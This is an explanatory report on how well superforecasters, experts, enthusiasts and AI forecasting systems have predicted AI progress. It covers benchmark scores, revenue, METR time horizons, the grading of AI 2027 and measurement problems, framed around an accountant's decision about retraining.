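The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes captured that year and the experts' was 600,000, but the machines captured 10,000. So the low AI forecasts did not come from a general habit of expecting technology to move slowly.

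Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the rule that extends the trend. This gives learners a reason to prefer a group's median to any one person's forecast, and to ask for an explanation when the median is far from the trend.

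### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the starting scores on some benchmarks. Epoch AI later published the outcomes.

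| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
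| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.38–0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The RE-Bench result is less certain than it looks, because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks two stronger, untested models might have scored higher. On OSWorld, the outcome was first published as 66.3 percent and later corrected to 72.6 percent, which raised the forecasters' error from about 6 points to nearly 13.

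Respondents underestimated progress on Cybench and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified. They expected both scores to improve by about 1.1 in log-odds from their levels after o3, but Cybench improved by 2.1 and SWE-bench Verified by 0.5. Forecasters who explained their Cybench answers often argued that the test was hard, without looking at how fast scores had been rising. Many also expected companies to hide good results, because a high score in hacking would invite scrutiny.

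Forecasters overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score by seven points. They reasoned that companies were competing on the benchmark and that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI finds those arguments sound and can't fully explain why the score stopped near 81 percent. Faulty questions probably account for only 5 to 10 percent of the test, and across all of Epoch AI's own runs, 87 percent of the problems were solved by at least one model.

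The survey also covered OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65 percent chance that the autonomy rating would do the same, and both did. They gave only a 30 percent chance that the rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, but it did too. Many had argued that AI would not invent new threats, but the rating could also rise if AI gave enough help to people with only basic training.

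Few groups expected faster AI progress than these 421 people, who still underestimated the revenue by nearly half. Most had come through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a one in ten chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

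### The LEAP panel and Todd's scoring

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gives a better idea of what a wider range of experts expects. The Forecasting Research Institute set it up to question the same people repeatedly over three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The experts were computer scientists, people in industry, economists and researchers at policy institutes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were predicting.

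The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and scored its forecasts and his own fourteen months later. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found that AI progress had already exceeded several forecasts for the end of 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
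| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the group averages) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters); 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

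By Todd's count, three of his own formal forecasts are within his stated ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. That count may change, and Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 could prove too high. He chose which forecasts to discuss, and his article is not an official scoring of the panel. Most forecasters on the panel correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, a matter of direct interest to learners.

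The forecasting errors are easier to use when expressed as time. AI reached the three-hour time horizon about eight months earlier than forecast, and the $90 billion came at least five months early. Todd did not expect AI to score 97 percent on FrontierMath until 2030, but the best AI came within three points of that more than three years sooner. If today's forecasts are too late by the same eight months as the time-horizon forecast, abilities expected in September 2028 would arrive in January 2028, when the accountant's agent course is due to have paid for itself.

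AI Digest's readers, a self-selected group of enthusiasts, did better at forecasting FrontierMath scores than a panel recruited for its expertise. The readers expected 40 percent by the end of 2025. Todd, who answered more than half a year later and was more optimistic than most of the panel, expected 32 percent by the end of 2026. Part of the gap may come from different starting scores, because Epoch AI's later measurement of o3 was well below the figure OpenAI had announced.

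### How researchers missed the mathematics

AI researchers made the largest recorded error on a question of this kind. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to one of the seven, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

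Other groups expected it sooner, but few came close. The median LEAP expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave 7 percent by December 2027. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and had assumed a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

In 2024, Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual review of public forecasts, marks this as false, but McLau's deadline was only about nine months too early, while the researchers' median was 28 years too late. McLau's forecast would have been more useful to someone planning several years of study.

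The December 2024 survey belongs to a series that the research group AI Impacts began in 2016. According to Planned Obsolescence, the first survey was fairly well calibrated overall, but progress was slower than respondents expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming. Respondents to the second survey, in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, thought it would take years for AI to be able to write an essay for a high-school history class, but it took months.

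Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median date given for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, so an unusually cautious sample probably does not explain the errors.

The wording of the question can change the answer by decades. The same researchers' median estimate for the full automation of all occupations was 2116, even though a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, add that different ways of putting the same question can move the estimate by ten to fifteen years. Dates that shift this much with the wording can't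 help anyone decide whether to start a two-year qualification.

### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might come to automate its own development. Two of its authors have since graded its many specific predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). In February, they estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario would take about eighteen months. By July, preliminary analysis had raised their estimate to about 75 percent, which would shorten that to about sixteen months.

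The scenario predicted some developments much too early. It predicted that AI's best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's market value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Revenue grew faster than predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, against a prediction of $18 billion, and by September 2026 the leading company's was about $65 billion, against a prediction of $38 billion.

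METR's 80 percent time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace predicted in the published chart, but that chart contained an error. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the curve that the forecasting model should have produced.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that overall progress was at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. By then they had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which the scenario had predicted badly, so part of the apparent improvement may come from grading a different set of predictions. They judged the scenario's account of early 2026, in which AI automates much of programming, to be very close to what happened. For mid-2026, they had predicted that China's government would merge its AI projects and give priority to acquiring computing power, and they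 saw no sign of either. Their largest numerical error was on how many Americans would name AI as a leading public problem, the same question on which the forecasts of AI Digest's readers had been too high.

The forecasters are grading their own work and have an interest in the result, but they publish the individual predictions, and the finding is unflattering enough to be credible. It is also a useful counterexample, because *AI 2027* overestimated progress on most measures.

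That changed in November on one measure. METR had estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's contribution to research was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model forecasts had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

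### Predictions that ran too high

*2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve predictions about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct and ten were wrong. In nine of those ten, AI advanced more slowly than predicted.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. The review marks this as false "in the relevant sense", on the grounds that the number of lines written isn't a fair measure. Others predicted that a single AI agent would replace half of white-collar jobs within six months, or that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, would reach 75 percent by the end of the year. The best score was 37.2 percent.

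The AI critic Gary Marcus made the correct prediction, which was that no single system would manage more than four of a set of tasks he had agreed on with the researcher Miles Brundage. A smaller list on an unsigned website, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), has a similar record. Of the five prominent predictions it had settled by September, only the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The other four overestimated how quickly AI would progress.

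According to the review, its sample is not representative, because people who expect dramatic change are more likely to announce it. The ledger is a deliberate collection of the loudest predictions. Neither can show how often AI experts in general are too optimistic, just as a survey of 421 enthusiasts can't show what the public expects. But the review and the ledger do refute the claim that everyone underestimates AI. The median forecasts of organised groups underestimated test scores and revenue, but bold individuals did not underestimate AI, and neither did forecasts on several questions about the world outside the tests.

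The kind of outcome explains much of the difference. A company can raise a benchmark score by releasing a better model. Replacing half of office workers also requires employers to reorganise their work, and changing public opinion requires millions of people to notice. Revenue doesn't fit this explanation, because it depends on customers and still grew faster than almost anyone forecast. The accountant therefore has reason not to apply the same correction to every forecast. Forecasts of audit test scores probably need to move earlier, but there is no good evidence that forecasts of job losses in audit do.

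### Which group to trust

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most over the past eighteen months. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

The 2022 tournament supports part of this ranking. Superforecasters gave the AI outcomes less than half the probability that experts did, but were just as accurate over all the questions. A likely reason is that they had earned their reputations on political and economic questions, where expecting little change is usually right. This habit helped them forecast rare events but made their forecasts about language models worse. The tournament also compared them with educated members of the public, whose overall accuracy would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

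Todd's verdict on company leaders is harder to check. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen. A one-year delay would be longer than the payback period of a ten-month course. Leaders also seldom attach probabilities to their statements, so nobody can calculate their calibration. They have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, but they also gain from investors' enthusiasm, which is a reason to discount what they say.

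Forecasters' long-term views are a poor guide to the accuracy of their short-term forecasts. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A learner choosing which forecasters to follow can ignore their long-term views and check how accurate their recent forecasts were.

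Even forecasters with good records can be wrong. Cotra came third out of the 421 respondents for 2025, but a year later she had to revise her time-horizon forecast for 2026 within weeks of making it.

### Why forecasts miss

The most common reason forecasts are too low is that forecasters expect progress to return to its older, slower rate. In early 2025, nobody could be sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd says his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Hedging like this is reasonable when the evidence is thin, but progress stayed on the faster trend, and about half of the estimates in an article he published that March were too low. He also gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up again, and he treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 10 to 12 percent, when it represents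 about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. By the end of 2025, he had corrected these mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

Many forecasts also start from an old figure. AI Digest told its respondents that the three companies' revenue was $4.7 billion, a total that relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the later figure. The old figure therefore explains roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had written about two- to threefold growth.

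Individuals also rely on outdated figures. In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to make 30 forecasts for 2027 and 2030. Some expected the best AI of 2027 to beat fewer than half of the entrants in a programming contest, although Carlini (2025) thought OpenAI's o1 could probably already beat half of them. Others forecast prices for using AI that were higher than that of a capable model already on sale. He suspected that these readers had last tried AI a year or two earlier. An accountant who formed an opinion of AI bookkeeping in 2025 could easily make the same mistake, and an afternoon with a current agent would correct it.

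Forecasts of AI's abilities may have been low partly because forecasts of spending were low. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence argued in 2023 that the cost would probably pass $1 billion by 2025, and that spending on this scale would bring another large jump in ability.

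Carlini's main finding was that people's ranges were too narrow. He asked for 90 percent confidence intervals, but on the programming question, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible result would fall inside more than half of them. Carlini had not yet graded the answers, but he could already tell that at least half of the respondents would be wrong, even though anyone could have answered "0 to 100 percent". He saw the same overconfidence across his questions, both among people who expected AI to take every job and among people who thought it a fad.

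Combining several experts' ranges gives a better idea of the real uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in LEAP experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, the combined range is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's. Suppose a typical expert expects an AI agent to complete between 76 and 92 percent of audit workpapers without error. If the panel's forecasts also centre on 84 percent, the panel's combined range would be about 73 to 95 percent.

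Nobody knows how much wider the forecast ranges still need to be. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to measure calibration, and benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which leaves little time to build a record on any one of them.

Informed people can make very different forecasts from the same model and data. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their *AI 2027* co-authors forecast when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's 80 percent range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 in April. By August, it was November 2027. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence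 should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, so a run of revisions in one direction suggests that each was too small. In November, the whole group revised its forecasts again, predicting that AI able to replace a company's human researchers, a harder job than programming, would probably arrive during 2027.

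## Which abilities are hard to forecast because they are hard to measure?

Most forecasts graded so far are about things that are easy to count, such as test scores and revenue. Much of a tax adviser's work is harder to score. When a client asks how to hand a family business to the next generation, good and bad advice may look the same until the tax authority challenges it years later. Researchers have little data on how well AI does this kind of work, so forecasters have little to extrapolate from.

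### Why progress is fastest on checkable tasks

A checkable task has a result that someone can verify quickly and clearly, such as code that must pass tests. AI companies use these tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a program scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A program can test code or compare an answer in mathematics within seconds, but it can't determine that quickly whether a research direction was worth choosing. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in programming and mathematics and is harder to apply where nobody can define success or confirm it soon.

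Benchmarks and training both need quick, clear scoring, so the abilities that researchers can measure best are largely the ones that companies can train best. METR noted in January that any task a program can grade can also become a training task. To avoid overstating AI's ability at real work, a gradable test would need more realistic tasks than the ones companies train on, and METR considers such tasks hard to make.

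METR designed its time-horizon tasks to be self-contained and scorable by a program. It therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project. The tasks leave out the knowledge that someone gains from handling the same client's affairs for years. AI agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original set, and their performance fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program.

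Whether work can be checked doesn't explain every difference in how well agents do it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform on the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 79 percent of checks on training runs. They failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. Engineers can test that kind of code for speed and errors, so the failures must have another cause. Perhaps the code belongs to a large system the agents don't know well.

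### METR's judgement tasks

METR's November measurements, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models scored the arguments less well than people did.

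These tasks resemble professional advice more than a coding test does, because designing an evaluation requires first deciding what is worth measuring. But the result on evaluation design is hard to interpret without a human comparison. Researchers discard many of their own ideas too, and Newsroom America doesn't report what share of human designs the same staff would have called useful.

The models are also improving. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Yet *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. The discrepancy may arise because METR set its bar lower than the standard its staff apply to evaluations they would use, or because "borderline" is too close to count as a pass.

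Two grades given in words a year apart show that models improved, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from them, so a forecaster can't say whether AI will design useful evaluations in three months or three years. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

METR's reviews of individual models still depend heavily on other evidence. For its September assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what it knew of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task that ends in a written report. In its November summary on Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". It was less sure about the model's wider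 abilities, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test from October, gives a more favourable picture of AI's judgement. It is meant to measure research taste, the ability to choose problems, design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, but it leaves out the choice of problem. Each of its eight tasks provides a problem from AI development, such as selecting data to train a language model, and a score to improve. The AI under test describes an experiment in words, without writing any of the code. A second AI carries out the experiment and reports back, and the first AI decides what to try next. A run can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

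Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline. Opus 5.5 was therefore compared with the best of about three people on each task, not the best of all 24. The compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the AI needed. For Opus 5.5 it was 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37, which means the AI would take about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123, including salary, with a human expert.

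The same experiment produced two different trends. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, measured against the expert's without regard to computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months. At those rates, the compute multiplier would grow 16-fold in a year and the quality of results by about 77 percent. This is probably because scores rise slowly late in a run, so an AI that does slightly better than the expert can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner. A company short of chips would care most about the compute multiplier, but a client who wants the best possible answer would care more about the quality of the final result.

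TasteVal measures judgement under favourable conditions. Opus 5.5 had a fixed problem and a clear score to improve, and scoring a result typically took less than ten minutes. The models that designed evaluations for METR had to work out what a good evaluation would look like. An AI could easily do well at the first kind of work and badly at the second, so the two results don't contradict each other.

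Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, the drops could be due to chance. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had been able to see their scores. Both models lost a similar proportion, so there is no sign that progress is slower when the score is hidden. If hiding the score really halves the multiplier, it undoes one doubling, which is about three months of progress at the recent pace.

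Neither the models nor the human experts invented anything, so invention doesn't distinguish them, at least on problems this small. Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 experiments from their best runs, and it found no component absent from the published literature. The human submissions contained none either. Twenty percent of them followed a known recipe, 72 percent combined known methods and 8 percent modified one.

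The experts were better than Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest people began by measuring how much the score varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

Another October paper, *rTaste* (2026), found a weakness in how agents choose between ideas. Agents read a recent paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments and predicted the outcomes. They were less good at judging their own proposals, and a team of agents did not, on average, propose measurably better experiments than a single agent. The paper also cites a METR risk assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no sign that any of them let agents decide what to research or how to spend the budget.

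### Gaps in the forecasting record

Data are limited even for tasks whose results can be checked. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public evidence up to 12 August 2026. The data could not support the planned analysis without strong assumptions, so Costa published an audit of the evidence instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems, an incomplete set that Costa selected partly for the planned analysis.

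Some forecasters try to predict a system's ability from the computing power used to train it. Costa found both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon for only seven of the 62 systems. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed model in the sample from 2026. The 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, all had compute estimates but no time horizons. The time horizons are missing partly because Costa used results from METR's revised set of tasks. METR measured several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but on its original tasks.

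Changes to a benchmark can look like changes in AI. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both its original and revised tasks, and found that a doubling on the original scale corresponded to a rise of about 2.3 times on the revised one. At that rate, an eightfold rise on the original scale would be about a twelvefold rise on the revised one. A forecaster who joins old measurements to new ones could mistake part of that difference for faster progress. The size of the distortion is uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for the 2.3 figure runs from 2.0 to 2.6.

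Costa made a similar comparison between MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models. Scores on the two tests rose at almost the same rate in log-odds, but MMLU-Pro scores rose about 1.3 times as fast in percentage points. This slightly favours using log-odds. With so few models, however, the comparison could reliably detect only distortions of about 25 percent or more. Detecting a 10 percent distortion would take about 23 models with scores on both tests.

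METR also produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73 percent), and only six of the 71 came from peer-reviewed publications. A flaw in METR's tasks could affect all 52 results, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. METR's share of all AI testing is probably smaller than 73 percent, because Costa was looking for models with time horizons.

For work that needs judgement, the choice of judge adds another source of error. Costa cites research in which the same answers received different scores when a different AI model judged them. If the judge for a benchmark of tax advice changed between 2027 and 2028, scores could rise even if the advice had not improved.

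### How saturation widens the uncertainty

METR estimates an AI's time horizon from which tasks it completes and which it fails. If the AI completes nearly all of them, its horizon could be slightly longer than the hardest tasks or many times longer. Similarly, someone who reads every line of an optician's chart may have good or exceptional eyesight.

The intervals on METR's revised tasks show the effect. The first three rows come from METR's January measurements, and the last is its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, corrected in March. The final column converts each interval into months of progress, assuming a doubling time of 4.3 months.

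| Model | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 7 months |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 16 months |

The interval for Opus 4.6 extends two and a half doublings above the estimate but just over one doubling below it, because the model failed too few long tasks to set a tight upper bound. In months of progress, the whole interval is wider than the ten months that the accountant's agent course needs to break even, and it describes a model that already existed. A forecast for January 2028 based on this measurement would have to add the uncertainty about future progress.

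In the spring, the newsletter Understanding AI argued that this problem made it impossible to tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November measurements, which include much longer tasks, suggest that the fast progress was real. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But the corrected interval for Opus 4.6 also includes a 40-hour week, so METR's earlier data could not rule out that Opus 4.6 already had the horizon later measured for Astra.

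Adding harder tasks helps for a while. When METR increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But timing people on such long tasks is expensive. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn allow for an expert's salary, four attempts at a 100-hour task would cost about $48,000.

### Professions whose work has no quick test

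An accountant might conclude that AI can't give good advice on family businesses because no benchmark has shown that it can. The strength of this argument depends on how likely it is that, if AI could, someone would have found and published the evidence.

Suppose the accountant starts out thinking it equally likely that AI has an ability and that it doesn't. For repairing software, where many groups test every important model, there might be a 95 percent chance that someone would have published evidence of the ability if it existed. If no evidence has appeared, the probability that AI has the ability falls from 50 percent to about 5 percent. For advice on family businesses, the chance of published evidence might be only 20 percent. The same silence then lowers the probability from 50 percent to 44 percent. (These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody publishes false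 evidence of an ability.)

The accountant still has no reason to assume that AI can do the work, because 44 percent is lower than 50. METR's results also suggest that models are weaker at judgement than at programming. But METR tested judgement about AI research, as did Jaffe and Sherburn, and we don't know how far their findings apply to judgement about a tax client.

A profession could measure judgement by asking experts to compare pieces of advice, but disagreements among the experts would limit the measurement. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals labelled by experienced researchers. Its creators looked for cases where people agreed, yet they estimate that other researchers agree with the labels only 77 percent of the time. An AI that scored 77 percent would therefore match a typical researcher. A higher score could mean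 better judgement, or only that the AI was better at predicting the labellers' preferences. With 92 pairs, chance could move a score of 77 percent by about nine points in either direction.

Professionals can make some of their work checkable by dividing it into smaller questions, as the auditors did when they wrote roughly ten checks for each workpaper. An adviser could check whether a plan for a family business applies the right tax rates, meets every deadline and mentions the main risks. A plan could pass all those checks and still be wrong for the family. Once a program can apply the checks, AI companies can use similar ones to train their systems. For the accountant, a new benchmark in tax planning could therefore be an early sign of faster progress, even if the first AI systems tested scored badly.

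## Can AI systems make these forecasts?

Several companies now sell AI forecasters, so the accountant could ask one how good audit agents will be in January 2028. The best AI forecasters of 2026 are about as accurate as skilled human forecasters on questions about politics, economics and other news. There is much less evidence on how well they forecast progress in AI.

### How an AI forecaster works

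An AI forecaster is usually a general language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that takes it through a research procedure. The forecasting website Metaculus runs 65 simple ones, which it calls bots. A typical bot searches the internet for news about a question and gives the results to its model. The model writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to happen, and then gives a probability. The bot makes this forecast five times and submits a combination of the answers.

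Specialised systems do more research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one such system, from Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for each, discards old or irrelevant results and gives the rest to several models. Another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) estimates that an AI can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, an AI forecaster from the company Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

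In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Alexander (2026) tried a system from the company FutureSearch. It took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources, and it gave a 7 percent chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Preseen's system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. All three could still be wrong, since they probably relied on much of the same evidence.

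### The Brier score

The Brier score is the square of the gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

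Developers can improve a bot's score without improving its research. Metaculus (2026) reviewed its tournaments and found that adjusting bots' probabilities with a formula fitted to earlier results lowered their Brier scores (lower is better) by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Many successful developers also stop their bots from giving extreme probabilities, because one confident mistake can cancel a season's gains.

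ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters, converts Brier scores into an index on which always answering 50 percent earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and general models with no special tuning just over 61. A forecaster would get 68.9 by giving a 68.9 percent chance to everything that happened and 31.1 percent to everything that didn't, which is a Brier score of about 0.097.

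### AI forecasters against skilled people

ForecastBench consists only of questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in any model's training data, as Epoch AI points out. Its dataset questions cover published series such as share prices and economic statistics, and its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, Cassi's, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

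Metaculus compares people and bots more directly, on the same questions at the same time. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten Pros, whom Metaculus chose for their forecasting records, with the ten best bots on 99 questions from early 2026, using one combined forecast per team for each question. The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability. The bots averaged −1.25, as if they had given 79 percent to outcomes the Pros gave 80 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could be the better one. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03, equivalent to 65 percent against the Pros' 80.

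The gap narrowed further over the summer, when the bots averaged −0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten individual Pros still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding bots to a team eventually stops helping as the team grows. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so someone who consults several AI forecasters is better off choosing a few good ones.

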